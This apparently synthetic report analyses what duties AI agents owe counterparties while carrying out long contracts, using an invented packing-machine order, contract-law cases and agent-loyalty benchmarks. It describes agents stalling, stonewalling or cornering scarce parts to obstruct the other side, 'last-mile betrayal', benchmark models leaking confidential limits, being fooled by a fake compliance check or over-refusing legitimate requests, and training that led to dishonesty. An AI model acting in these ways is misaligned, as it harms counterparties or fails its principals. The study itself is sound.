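# Duties of AI agents not to hinder counterparties in long-running transactions

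## What it means for an AI agent to hinder a counterparty

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf. Companies have begun to use such agents to find suppliers, negotiate prices and place orders. But much of the work in a contract comes after it is signed, when someone has to arrange deliveries, approve documents, book inspections and release payments. Over those weeks or months, each side gets many chances to block, delay or burden the other without breaching the written terms. This report is about what duties, if any, an agent should have towards the other side during that time. Most of the relevant law and economics is about people and firms, and work extending it to AI agents is recent and incomplete.

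### Parties, terms and two kinds of duty

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the transaction, with its own principal and usually its own agent. The deployer is whoever puts an agent to work, often but not always the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows why the difference between principal and deployer matters. A user asks a shopping agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user is the principal, the company is the deployer, and a human agent who did the same would have broken the legal duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai's larger complaint is that computer scientists have studied the relation between user and agent at length but have neglected the third parties the agent deals with,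 including counterparties.

Express terms are those the parties stated in their agreement. Implied terms are duties that courts or legislation add to it. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For instance, many legal systems require delivery within a reasonable time when a contract of sale gives no delivery date. Implied authority, unlike an implied term, concerns the relationship between an agent and its principal. It covers what the agent can reasonably assume its principal has allowed, such as choosing a courier when told only to send a document overnight.

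"Duty" has two senses that should be kept distinct. A legal duty falls on the person or firm behind the agent, who may have to pay if the agent's conduct breaches it. A rule of conduct is built into the agent by its developer or deployer, through training or instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave, gives an example of the second kind. When Claude negotiates for one person against an agent acting for another, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous too, but it need not follow that agent's instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it turns adversarial.

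A firm does not owe damages merely because its agent falls short of this standard, and it can breach a contract even if its agent followed every rule the developer gave it. "Considerate" is also too loose a standard to determine whether an agent has to answer a request for site access by Thursday.

### How far agents deal across company boundaries

In a demonstration at an AI conference in November 2026, an agent for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent for an Indian firm, Pharcos, for over 30 million rupees (about $323,000). The two agents negotiated and executed the deal autonomously on a platform owned by the Russian bank Sber. Chugueva (2026) reports the deal in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, and the account ends with the purchase.

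Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a larger trial with smaller stakes. For one week, agents representing 69 of the company's employees traded the employees' belongings on an internal message board without human approval of any deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, so the agents had almost nothing left to do after agreeing to a deal.

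In dealings between companies, commonly only one side uses an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. The suppliers' negotiators are still human. Freight firms' agents also negotiate rates with carriers, who are still mostly represented by humans. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of what already works, but the businesses they consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept outward-facing agents on narrow tasks with strict guardrails.

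Payment by agents is also at an early stage. Visa and Lianlian (2026) announced in July that Lianlian's agent had found a supplier, ordered a product sample and paid for it, all within preset spending controls. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) suggests that in consumer markets, agents mostly do not make even this kind of payment yet.

People keep control longest over long-term contracts. 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, recounts an October 2026 interview with Vladimir Keil, whose company Lio sells purchasing agents. Keil's customers start by approving each round of a negotiation, then let the agent handle purchases worth thousands of dollars alone, and later hundreds of thousands. For long-term supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps specialist engineers involved throughout. Keil has a product to sell, but it is plausible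 that, as he says, firms lose money because one part that arrives two weeks late can hold up a whole project, perhaps after a purchasing manager missed one confirmation among 500 emails. If he is right, firms have a strong reason to let agents carry out contracts as well as negotiate them.

None of these cases involves agents of different companies carrying out a contract together over weeks. The arbitration body AAA-ICDR writes in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* that the "hard questions begin where the transaction ends", and expects courts to apply doctrines to them that were not designed for autonomous agents. The following example is therefore invented and somewhat ahead of current practice.

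### The machine order

A food company orders a packing machine for $100,000. The supplier must build it, install it and get it through a test at the buyer's plant by day 60, and payment is due when it passes. The supplier has hired an installer, who needs twelve days on site. The plant's only free test slot before the deadline is on day 58. Under the contract, the buyer approves the installation drawings, and both sides must agree to any change to the specification. The buyer, the supplier and the installer each have an agent that handles messages, documents, bookings and purchases.

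Here are five things the buyer's agent might do. They are separate cases, not a sequence.

- **(a) Silence.** On day 40 the supplier's agent asks for access to the site so that the installer can begin. The buyer's agent never answers. Installation at the plant obviously requires someone to open the gate, but no express term sets a time for a reply or requires one at all.
- **(b) Revisions.** The supplier's agent submits the drawings. The buyer's agent asks for a revision, then another, then another, each time for a small and arguable reason. The buyer has a right of approval, and the contract puts no limit on the number of rounds.
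- **(c) The test slot.** The buyer's agent gives the day-58 slot to another supplier, whose machine is also waiting. The contract requires a test by day 60 but reserves no slot.
- **(d) The part.** The machine needs a controller that is scarce. The buyer's agent buys the last stock on the market, as spares for other equipment. The buyer never promised to stay out of the market for controllers.
- **(e) The change.** The motor in the specification has become expensive, and the supplier's agent asks to fit an equivalent one. The buyer's agent agrees only if the price drops by $8,000. No term governs what either side can ask in return for its consent.

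The parties would struggle to rule out every form of hindrance by writing a longer contract. If it required a reply to access requests within two days, the buyer's agent could reply on the second day with a question. If it capped revisions at three, the third could call for a complete redraw. Riedl and Desai point out that in a complex environment it is impractical, if not impossible, to list every acceptable behaviour or every constraint. They are writing about a principal's instructions to its agent and do not extend the point to contracts between two firms, but contract drafters face the same difficulty.

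The machine order has both kinds of gap. The contract has no term on controllers, and the buyer's instruction to its agent ("keep critical spares in stock") has no exception for parts that a supplier needs. The agent can therefore deprive the supplier of a component without anyone at the food company having decided to do so. Reid and colleagues call this the specification-execution gap. A principal may commit to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets its task while it runs. An agent has no access to a company's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them.

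### Why the length of the deal matters

If the food company had bought a finished machine off the shelf, most of these acts would be impossible or harmless. But over sixty days, the steps depend on each other. The installer needs twelve days and the test is on day 58, so the installer must get access by day 46 to have the machine ready on the evening of day 57. If one more day of silence delays access until day 47, the supplier misses the only test slot and therefore the deadline.

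The supplier's position also weakens as it spends money. Suppose the machine costs $80,000 to build and install. On day 1 the supplier would refuse any price below that. By day 40 it has spent $70,000 and needs another $10,000 to finish. The machine is made to the buyer's dimensions and would fetch only $20,000 elsewhere. Leaving lawsuits aside, the supplier now does better to finish than to walk away at any price above $30,000, so the lowest price it would accept has fallen by $50,000. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits this kind of dependence to get better terms. The supplier's agent can do the same to a buyer that has already scrapped its old packing machine.

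A longer transaction also leaves more time for surprises. Riedl and Desai imagine one on a single errand, where an agent sent to buy eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu must choose between paying a much higher price and going without a staple. During a sixty-day order, a motor can double in price or a part can run short, and each such event forces the two sides to agree on something new, possibly when one of them can no longer withdraw without serious loss.

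Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its firm to something across a company boundary, the firm cannot reverse the commitment alone, and the remedies (cooperation, contractual dispute procedures, the courts) all work at human or legal speed. Outside help therefore tends to arrive late, and a ruling in month six cannot bring back the slot on day 58. They also describe last-mile betrayal, a strategy possible only in a long relationship, in which an agent builds trust over many exchanges and defects when the stakes are highest.

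### Hindrance, default, error and hard bargaining

Hindrance here means conduct that prevents or delays the other side's performance or makes it costlier. Such conduct may or may not be wrongful.

Simple non-performance is a party's failure to do what it owes. If the machine passes its test and the buyer does not pay, the buyer is in breach, but it has not hindered the supplier, who has already finished. Hindrance makes it harder or impossible for the other side to do what it owes. When the buyer's agent ignores the access request, the supplier misses a contractual date, and anyone who looks only at the dates will conclude that the supplier defaulted. If the contract had required the buyer to give access by day 42, the buyer's silence would be both non-performance and hindrance.

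Incompetence is harder to separate from hindrance because the two can look identical from outside. Language-model agents lose track of tasks over long contexts, so an agent that requests a fourth revision may no longer have the first three requests in view. Agents from different firms can also attach different meanings to the same field. If the supplier's agent files its request as an "access notice" and the buyer's agent treats notices as needing no reply, both have followed their own conventions and the installer still can't get in. Reid and colleagues class failures like this as miscoordination, as distinct from strategic failures, in which the agents' principals have divergent interests. The supplier loses the same days either way, but the remedy differs, and perhaps the blame, since a shared vocabulary will not stop an agent that delays on purpose. Much incompetence also hinders no counterparty.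 Riedl and Desai, for example, cite a shopping bot that spent $31.43 of its user's money on a dozen eggs.

Hard bargaining seeks a better deal without taking away the other side's ability to perform the existing one. In case (e), the supplier can still buy the expensive motor and deliver exactly what it promised; it loses a saving to which it had no right. Agents can also bargain for substantial gains without obstructing anyone. In mixed markets that Anthropic ran alongside the real one in Project Deal, a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than a weaker one did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

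Where the line falls depends on the facts, however. If the specified motor has gone out of production, the supplier cannot perform without the buyer's consent, and a demand for $8,000 starts to look like a charge for the only way to reach the test. Case (d) is hard to classify for a different reason. Buying controllers on the open market is ordinary commerce, and it hinders the supplier only because of an order the buyer itself placed.

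### Four views

The first view is that an agent owes the counterparty only what its principal agreed to, and owes its loyalty to the principal. The second view adds that the agent should not prevent the other side from performing, an idea with a long history in contract law. The third is that the agent should also take the steps that the other side's performance requires, such as answering an access request. The fourth is that the parties should replace open-ended duties with commitment protocols, which are machine-readable statements of who owes what to whom, when it is due and how it is discharged. The parties would then have agreed in advance on the consequence of an unanswered request.

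Each of these can be a view about the law or about how to build agents, and someone could consistently want courts to enforce only the written terms while wanting developers to train agents that cooperate. The five cases show where the views differ. Case (a) depends on whether doing nothing can wrong a counterparty. In (b), the difficulty is whether any rule fixed in advance can distinguish a fussy but honest reviewer from one that is stalling. Giving up the test slot in (c) may cost the buyer money, so a duty to keep it for the supplier has to be reconciled with the agent's loyalty to its principal. In (d), it may matter why the agent bought the controllers, if an agent's reasons can be established at all. Case (e) raises the question of how much advantage an agent may take of a counterparty that can no longer leave.

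## The view that agents owe only agreed terms and loyalty

On this view, the food company's agent should keep the promises in the contract, obey the law, and otherwise do whatever is best for the food company. If the supplier wanted a right to site access within two days of asking, it could have bargained for one, perhaps by accepting a lower price.

Many courts read implied terms into contracts, including terms against obstructing the other side, and an agent that obeys the law must respect those too. So anyone who thinks agents should owe only the written terms must also argue that courts should not add others. The best-known argument for this comes from contract formalism, the position that courts should enforce commercial contracts largely as written.

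### Why firms might prefer the bare text

In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), the legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott limit their argument to contracts between firms. They think the law should help firms maximise their joint gain from a deal, since the firms can divide that gain through the price. If a judge adds a duty in the name of fairness and it lowers the joint gain, later firms will spend money drafting contracts that avoid it.

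Part of the case for this view is about how courts should interpret contracts. A court can read the text alone, or it can also consider the negotiations, emails and customs of the trade. More evidence makes a mistake less likely, but it costs money. Suppose a buyer owes a supplier $40,000 under the correct reading of their contract. A court that reads only the text awards $20,000 or $60,000 with equal probability, and the case costs each side $5,000. A court that hears all the evidence always awards $40,000, but the case costs each side $25,000. On average, the supplier nets $35,000 in the first court and $15,000 in the second, while the buyer pays a total of $45,000 in the first and $65,000 in the second. Before they know how a dispute will turn out, both therefore prefer the text-only court.

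Schwartz and Scott are also sceptical of default rules that judges supply. A precise default will suit few firms, while a broad one, such as "act reasonably", will suit more. But a broad default depends on facts that courts struggle to check, and it gives a party that regrets the deal something to litigate. For example, a supplier that is late for its own reasons could blame the buyer's slow replies.

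Their argument was not about AI agents, but it extends to them fairly easily. An agent can check a written deadline before each of a thousand small decisions, which it can't do with "be reasonable". A firm whose agents run thousands of contracts can also focus on average outcomes.

A small supplier with $70,000 sunk in one machine can't absorb such errors, and they don't always even out. In case (b), a literal reading of the buyer's unlimited right of approval favours the buyer every time. A formalist would reply that a supplier who sees such a term will charge more for the machine. That is true, but I suspect few suppliers think about the number of drawing revisions when they set a price.

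Firms also often choose vague language. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, quotes economists puzzled that even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases like "best efforts" and "good faith". Formalist courts can enforce these phrases because the parties wrote them, and Scott himself, writing with George Triantis, later argued that vague terms can be a sensible choice. But if firms sometimes want open-ended duties, a contract's silence is weaker evidence that the parties wanted none.

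### What loyalty requires

The other half of the view comes from agency law, which governs people who agree to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the duties this law imposes, drawing on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything it does within the relationship and put the principal's interests ahead of its own. This duty is meant to spare the principal from having to list every wish in advance. The duty of care requires the competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more from an agent with special skills. An agent must also stay within its authority, pass on what it learns, and avoid conduct that could injure the principal's business.

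Agency law protects third parties, but mainly by settling who is bound by a deal. An agent that conceals its principal's existence or identity is itself liable on the contract. A principal cannot keep the good deals its agent makes and disown the bad ones because, as Desai and Riedl point out, nobody could then rely on agents. These rules let the supplier hold the food company to its promises but don't entitle the supplier to help from the food company's agent.

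None of these duties binds the software itself. Agency requires both sides to consent, which software cannot do, and software does not fear liability, which is how the law disciplines human agents. Whether the company running the agent owes loyalty depends largely on its terms of service. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty or care. Greenwood wants companies that sell agents to accept these duties by contract. For now, calling an AI agent "loyal" mostly means that its developer has built loyalty in as a rule of conduct.

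This kind of loyalty already rules out much hindrance. The food company wants a packing machine, so an agent that ignores the access request fails its principal as well as the supplier. But suppose that by day 40 a rival sells an equivalent machine for $85,000. The food company would then save $15,000 if the supplier missed day 60 and the contract let the buyer cancel, so the same duty of loyalty would give the agent a reason not to answer the request.

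Desai and Riedl describe a similar problem in computer science. A chess program that can only move pieces will try to win by playing chess, but one that can do more might try to win by distracting its opponent, or by making illegal moves while the opponent is distracted.

### How loyal current agents are

Two benchmarks test whether language models serve their principals faithfully. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model negotiates for a person over something like a refund, a hospital bill or a used bicycle. The benchmark pairs each of 252 situations with seven counterparty tactics, for 1,764 scenarios. The model receives some private facts, a limit it must never go beyond, and a range of offers it may accept only after asking its principal. In 30% of the situations the principal tightens the limit partway through.

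The counterparty is a script that makes concessions step by step, but if the model reveals its principal's limit, the script offers exactly that amount and moves no further. Liu counts a run as a faithful success if the model reaches the right outcome (a deal within the limit if one is possible, and otherwise no deal) without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

A simple rule-based program did this in 92% of the test scenarios. The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested did so in 6% to 75%, and 48% of the agreements they reached involved at least one breach. Most models stayed within the limit more reliably than they kept it secret. One model told a broadband company that its client would complain to the regulators unless they agreed on at least $145, and got $145. Another gave out a passport number because the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance check.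 When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit to the rule-based program's messages, the program's share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero. The drop to zero is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent is harsher than most current models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested agents against a language model that played the counterparty and probed, flattered and pressured them. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 items, and Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core of 36 under three prompts. An automatic check searched for leaked facts, and two other models judged whether the agent had failed its principal. Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, almost always by refusing legitimate requests rather than leaking facts. Li and Shi then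 tried prompts and several training methods, but none kept both leaks and refusals low.

These results support part of the case for loyalty. Agents that volunteer information get exploited, and an instruction to look after the counterparty could make that worse. Stronger models than those tested are now available (Liu included no frontier commercial models), so the failure rates may well be lower today.

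But both benchmarks measure how well the agent serves its principal, not whether it obstructs the other side. Liu's definition of candour covers false claims to the counterparty, but the published results omit them. Stonewalling appears only as a tactic that the tested model has to overcome, for instance by escalating the complaint. Li and Shi test whether agents protect third parties' secrets, such as the names of witnesses, but not whether they let the other side perform a contract. Liu's episodes end as soon as there is a deal, or after ten turns at most, so performance never starts.

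Training for loyalty may make hindrance more likely. Li and Shi's loyalty prompt describes the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. That is good advice against a scammer, but on day 40 of the machine order the supplier's urgency is real, and an agent with this prompt might discount it. Nobody seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi cite. Anthropic found that training the previous model in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Without that training, the next model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

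### Whether AI could close the gaps

If contracts covered every contingency, parties would have little need for implied duties. AI might bring this about by making contracts much cheaper to write.

Rinehart takes up this idea using a model by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. The model separates front-end costs (foreseeing contingencies and drafting terms for them) from back-end costs (producing evidence and proving a breach). Even tiny front-end costs make it optimal to leave a contract incomplete, however much money is at stake. Back-end costs, however large, do not have this effect.

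The reason is that each increase in precision costs more than the last and brings less benefit. Suppose a contract distinguishes ten grades of performance. Adding an eleventh means drafting rules to separate it from the others, and the number of pairs to tell apart rises from 45 to 55. Yet the new grade improves the outcome only in the few cases that fall between two old ones. Back-end costs work differently because the parties pay to verify only what happened.

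Rinehart, not the economists, applies this to AI. If language models can draft clauses and explore unlikely scenarios for almost nothing, front-end costs fall and contracts should become more complete. As a rough illustration of how much more complete, suppose the loss from having only *n* grades is *c*/*n*², and distinguishing them costs *kn*²/2. The total is lowest when *n*⁴ = 2*c*/*k*, so cutting the drafting cost *k* by a factor of 10,000 gives only ten times as many grades. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but drafting would still cost something, and in the economists' model any front-end cost leaves gaps.

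Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), propose filling the gaps during performance instead. The parties agree on a general objective, and software turns it into specific obligations as new information arrives. For the machine order, the objective might be a working machine by day 60 at the lowest joint cost. On day 40 the software would require the buyer to open the gate.

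This would settle case (a), but it gives little support to the view that agents owe only the agreed terms. An instruction to minimise joint cost is already a broad duty to cooperate, applied by software instead of a judge. The system would also depend on what the two agents reported. If the buyer's agent falsely reported that the plant was closed until day 50, the system would give the wrong instruction, so the parties would still need a duty not to mislead it.

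Verifying compliance with a term is harder than writing the term. Rinehart doubts that data logs or a model's explanations of its own conduct would meet legal standards of proof, and says that probabilistic systems make it harder to tell intention from accident. The food company and the supplier could easily write that the buyer "shall request revisions only for genuine technical reasons", but if the buyer's agent then asked for a fourth revision, the supplier would still have to prove that the reason was not genuine.

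### What developers ask of their models

The major developers' published rules mostly concern principals, but they require more than loyalty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should give some weight to. A counterparty belongs only to the second group.

The constitution goes beyond loyalty in three ways. Claude should care about the wellbeing of the people it deals with, even when they are not its principals. Ethics generally takes priority over helpfulness, so a principal cannot simply order Claude to do someone serious harm. The most definite addition is that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which includes the other side in a negotiation. Claude may still keep information to itself. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer useful information,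 but describes this as something Claude does for users.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stays closer to pure loyalty in its general rules. It ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and a message from the supplier's agent would normally arrive in one of those forms. The fixed rules include bans on breaking the law and causing direct physical harm to people. These rules protect everyone, including counterparties, but they would not oblige an agent to answer an access request, and breaking a contract is not usually illegal in the way that fraud is. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention counterparties.

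OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes treat inaction as the safe choice. Under the Model Spec, a model should do nothing if two fixed rules conflict. Anthropic wants Claude to stop when Anthropic tells it to, partly because stopping is rarely harmful. Treating inaction as safe seems right for most tasks, but in a long-running transaction, an agent that does nothing on day 40 can make the other side miss its only test slot.

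### The five acts

If the buyer's agent owes only the agreed terms and loyalty, it breaches no duty to the supplier in any of the five cases, though it may still fail the food company.

- **(a) Silence.** The agent should answer if the food company still wants the machine, because a competent agent would. If the $85,000 rival has appeared, it has no such reason.
- **(b) Revisions.** The contract permits every round. Anthropic's honesty rule would forbid the agent to invent a defect in the drawings, but not to raise a real and trivial one.
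- **(c) The test slot.** The agent may give the slot away if the other supplier's machine is worth more to the food company. It should count the cost of a late packing machine first.
- **(d) The part.** The agent may buy the controllers. If it knows that the food company's own order depends on them, it should tell someone there before it does.
- **(e) The change.** The agent may ask for $8,000. This is the case where the view is most convincing, since the supplier can still deliver the motor it promised.

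The view is harder to defend when a principal could profit from the supplier's dependence. No term specifies when the buyer must open the gate, so the buyer's agent could offer access on day 40 in exchange for a lower price. By then the supplier would accept any price above $30,000. A loyal agent would seem bound to make that offer. But a supplier that expected this would not have taken the order at $100,000, and the buyer would have no machine.

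Formalists can answer that both firms will foresee this and write a term about access. The firms probably would do so for site access, but they seem much less likely to think of the controllers.

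## The view that agents should not prevent performance

Since at least 1838, judges have applied the rule that a party that stops the other side from performing cannot then rely on the failure. American lawyers call this the prevention doctrine, and Australian and English lawyers call it the prevention principle. The food company's agent would conflict with this rule if it offered site access on day 40 in exchange for a lower price. On the second view, an AI agent should follow the same rule. It stays loyal to its principal and need not help the counterparty, but it may not prevent the counterparty from doing what it promised.

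This duty conflicts with loyalty less often than it might seem. If the $85,000 rival machine appears, switching to it saves the food company money only if the company can cancel once day 60 has passed without a test. If the company caused the delay, a court may refuse to let it cancel, and it could then owe the supplier for the abandoned machine as well. A loyal agent that knows the law therefore has much less reason to obstruct.

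The duty is also close to what the two firms would probably have agreed to if they had discussed it. The supplier's $100,000 price covered building and installing a machine, but not doing so while the buyer kept the gate shut. In *Co-operation and Prevention in Contract Law*, the legal scholar Ryan Catterwell justifies the rule similarly, arguing that a bargain needs protection from the people who made it. He is less satisfied with the familiar explanation that nobody should profit from their own wrong, because it assumes that the obstruction was wrong. On his account, parties may still pursue their own interests, and the law forbids only conduct that undermines the bargain to an unacceptable degree. A formalist would object that this standard is too broad, and the cases partly support that objection.

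### Two negative duties

Catterwell sorts the Australian cases under four duties. Two require positive steps and are the subject of the third view. The other two are negative. Under the prevention principle, a party must not prevent or delay the other side's performance. Under what Australian lawyers call the negative covenant, a party must not defeat the purpose of its own promise.

The prevention principle comes from nineteenth-century building disputes in which owners delayed builders and then claimed compensation for late completion. In *Barque Quilpué v Brown*, an English shipping case of 1904, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams described an implied agreement in every contract that neither party will do anything to prevent the other from performing "or to delay him in performing it". The words about delay matter most in a long-running transaction, because the buyer's agent can make the supplier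 miss its deadline just by keeping the installer out until day 47, without damaging the machine.

The negative covenant deals with promises that a party could keep to the letter and still make worthless. In one of Catterwell's examples, a publisher had promised to submit proofs to its client before publication, but no term required it to wait for the client's approval. The court held that the publisher could not publish without approval, since submitting the proofs would otherwise have little point. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake. If the machine contract required the supplier only to submit its drawings to the buyer, the supplier's agent could send them at 9:00, order the steel cut at 9:01, and still comply with the text.

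A harder case, *Adaz Nominees v Castleway*, concerned a property developer that paid a service provider an annual fee based on its group's profits. Just before the contract ended, the developer gave $20 million to a charitable foundation set up by the family that controlled the group. The gift reduced the profits and therefore the fee. All three judges agreed the contract allowed the developer to deduct the donation. Two still found a breach, because the donation deprived the provider of much of its pay. The third thought the provider was entitled only to the fee the contract defined, which is roughly the formalist view.

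Under a related line of cases, a party may not destroy the circumstances that a contract depends on. In *Stirling v Maitland* (1864), an insurance company had appointed an agent and later ended the agency by transferring its business to another company. The court held that someone who makes an arrangement that relies on a continuing state of affairs impliedly promises not to end that state of affairs by their own choice. The barrister Joanne Wicks gives an older example in *Contractual Terms Relating to Performance and Breach* (2019). Mr Stone agreed to marry Miss Short within a reasonable time of her asking, and then married Miss Collins. Miss Short had never asked, but she could sue because he had made it impossible to keep his promise.

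In *Duval v 11-13 Randolph Crescent Ltd* (Kitchin, 2020), the UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a block of flats. The leases banned certain alterations outright, and the landlord had promised to enforce the ban against one tenant if another asked. The court held that the landlord could not license the banned work, because a licence would leave the landlord with nothing to enforce.

An agent with many tasks could disable its principal in this way by accident. For example, the food company's agent might see empty space on the factory floor and rent it out for storage, when the packing machine was supposed to go there.

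### Working through the test

The facts of the New York case *Patterson v. Meyerhofer* (Bartlett, 1912) are close to case (d), in which the buyer's agent buys the last controllers. A man agreed to sell a woman four houses for $23,000. She knew that he did not own them yet and that he planned to buy them at a foreclosure sale. Before the sale, she told him that she would not perform the contract and would buy the houses for herself. She then outbid him on all four, paying $5,595 for each, $155 less per house than the contract price.

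The trial judge saw nothing wrong with this, since the contract did not forbid her to bid. New York's highest court disagreed and awarded the seller $620, the profit he had lost on the four houses. It did not matter that she had ended up with the houses, as the contract intended, because they were supposed to go to the seller first.

**Conduct.** A court first has to identify what the other side had to do and what stopped them. The seller had to acquire the houses, and the buyer's bids stopped him. On Catterwell's account, the conduct must make it impossible to perform, or to perform on time. Hindrance is broader because it includes making performance more expensive. If the buyer had bid and lost, the seller would have paid more for the houses but could still have delivered them, so by this standard the buyer would not have prevented performance.

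Courts disagree about whether conduct that prevents performance must also be a breach of contract or wrongful in some other way. In building disputes, many hold that it need not be. An owner who orders extra work under a clause that permits it has done nothing wrong, but cannot claim compensation for delay if the extra work makes the builder late. Outside building disputes, the Court of Appeal in Victoria, Australia, has required the conduct to be at least "wrongful".

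Section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, also requires a breach. It concerns conditions, which are events that must occur before a party has to perform. In the machine order, passing the test is a condition of payment. Under section 245, if a party's breach contributes materially to the failure of a condition, that party has to perform anyway.

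The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the doctrine on this basis in *Snow Phipps v KCAKE* (2021). The investment firm Kohlberg had agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations, for $550 million and then tried to withdraw. The seller could force the sale only if the loans for it were in place, and they were not. But Kohlberg had promised to use its reasonable best efforts to obtain them, and the court found that it had broken that promise, according to *Snow Phipps Group v KCAKE Acquisition*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The court ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase (Salerno, McDonald and Langston, 2021, *Delaware Court Orders Up Prevention Doctrine to Require Reluctant Buyer to Close*).

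Requiring a breach matters less than it seems to, because courts can find that the party breached an implied duty. Bartlett reasoned that by agreeing to buy houses the seller still had to acquire, the buyer had impliedly promised not to stop him from acquiring them. Her bids therefore broke that promise as well as preventing him from performing.

Bartlett found in every contract a promise not to "intentionally and purposely" prevent the other side's performance. Delaware requires deliberate action but not bad faith. In 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this standard to Nano Dimension, which had agreed to buy Desktop Metal, subject to approval by the government committee that reviews foreign investment. After a change of board, Nano dragged out the approval process while Desktop ran short of cash. Nano then argued that Desktop had failed a condition about not going bankrupt. The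 court found that the condition had not failed, and that Nano could not have relied on it even if it had, because Nano's own "slow rolling" would have contributed to the failure.

In Australia, the Victorian court looks only at the effect of a party's conduct, not at the reasons for it. This test suits software agents, whose reasons may be hard to establish, but it also covers accidental conduct.

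**Cause.** *Bensons v Key Infrastructure*, another case that Catterwell describes, shows how a claim can fail at this stage. A property developer had promised a consulting company $2 million if it obtained a planning permit by 31 December 2016. The local council was slow, and by May the company could meet the deadline only by going to a tribunal. It applied on 18 May, and the same day the developer wrote that any such application would breach their contract. The company withdrew the application, revived it several weeks later, and got the permit after the deadline.

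The court decided that the developer's letter was not an operative reason for the delay, although it looks like an obvious cause. The company had wanted legal advice about its chances and knew that it would have to pay the costs of the application. It also didn't need the developer's permission. The result depended on how the company had made its decision, which could be awkward for AI agents. A deferential agent might have withdrawn the application solely because the developer told it to, and the developer would then have prevented performance by sending the same letter.

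Courts state the causal test differently. Some Australian judges ask whether the conduct took away a substantial chance of performing. In Delaware, the innocent party must show that the breach made the condition less likely to be met. The party in breach can then escape by proving that the condition would have failed anyway.

Suppose the buyer's agent ignores the access request until day 48, but the installer was busy elsewhere until day 48 too. In Delaware, the buyer could prove that the supplier would have missed the test slot regardless. Australian building law may be kinder to the supplier. A builder's own contribution to the delay does not necessarily excuse the owner, provided that the owner's conduct would ordinarily have made it impossible to finish on time. (Working out who lost which days is often difficult in itself.)

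**Risk.** Finally, the contract may already have placed the risk on the party that failed to perform. World Energy relied on the doctrine without success in *World Energy, LLC v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc* (Zurn, 2026), which the Court of Chancery decided in July. Air Products was converting World Energy's refinery to make renewable jet fuel, and World Energy owed it monthly payments. World Energy repeatedly missed these payments and argued that Air Products had caused this by failing to do the work that would have made the refinery profitable.

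Vice Chancellor Zurn rejected the argument mainly because the payments did not depend on the work. They were due from the start, whatever the refinery produced, and Air Products had not guaranteed a schedule. World Energy also complained that Air Products had terminated the contract for its own commercial reasons, after activist investors attacked the project. Zurn held that the motive was irrelevant because the missed payments had triggered an express right to terminate.

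### What a party loses by preventing performance

In the simplest case, the obstructing party loses the right to complain about the resulting delay. If the buyer kept the installer out until day 47, it cannot cancel on the ground that the supplier missed the day 60 deadline. In building contracts, the fixed deadline may no longer apply. The builder then has a reasonable time to finish, and the owner loses any agreed daily charge for lateness.

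A court may also excuse a condition, as in *Snow Phipps*. Legal systems differ most about what happens next. *Mackay v Dick* (1881) concerned the sale of a steam-powered digger for railway construction. According to *No Doctrine of Deemed Fulfilment in English Law*, by the law firm Candey, the buyer had to pay if the digger could move 350 cubic yards of clay a day from a properly prepared face. The buyer failed to give it a fair test, and the House of Lords allowed the seller to recover the price. Lord Watson, one of the judges, reasoned that the law should treat the condition as fulfilled because the buyer had prevented it. Australian courts still accept a version of this idea.

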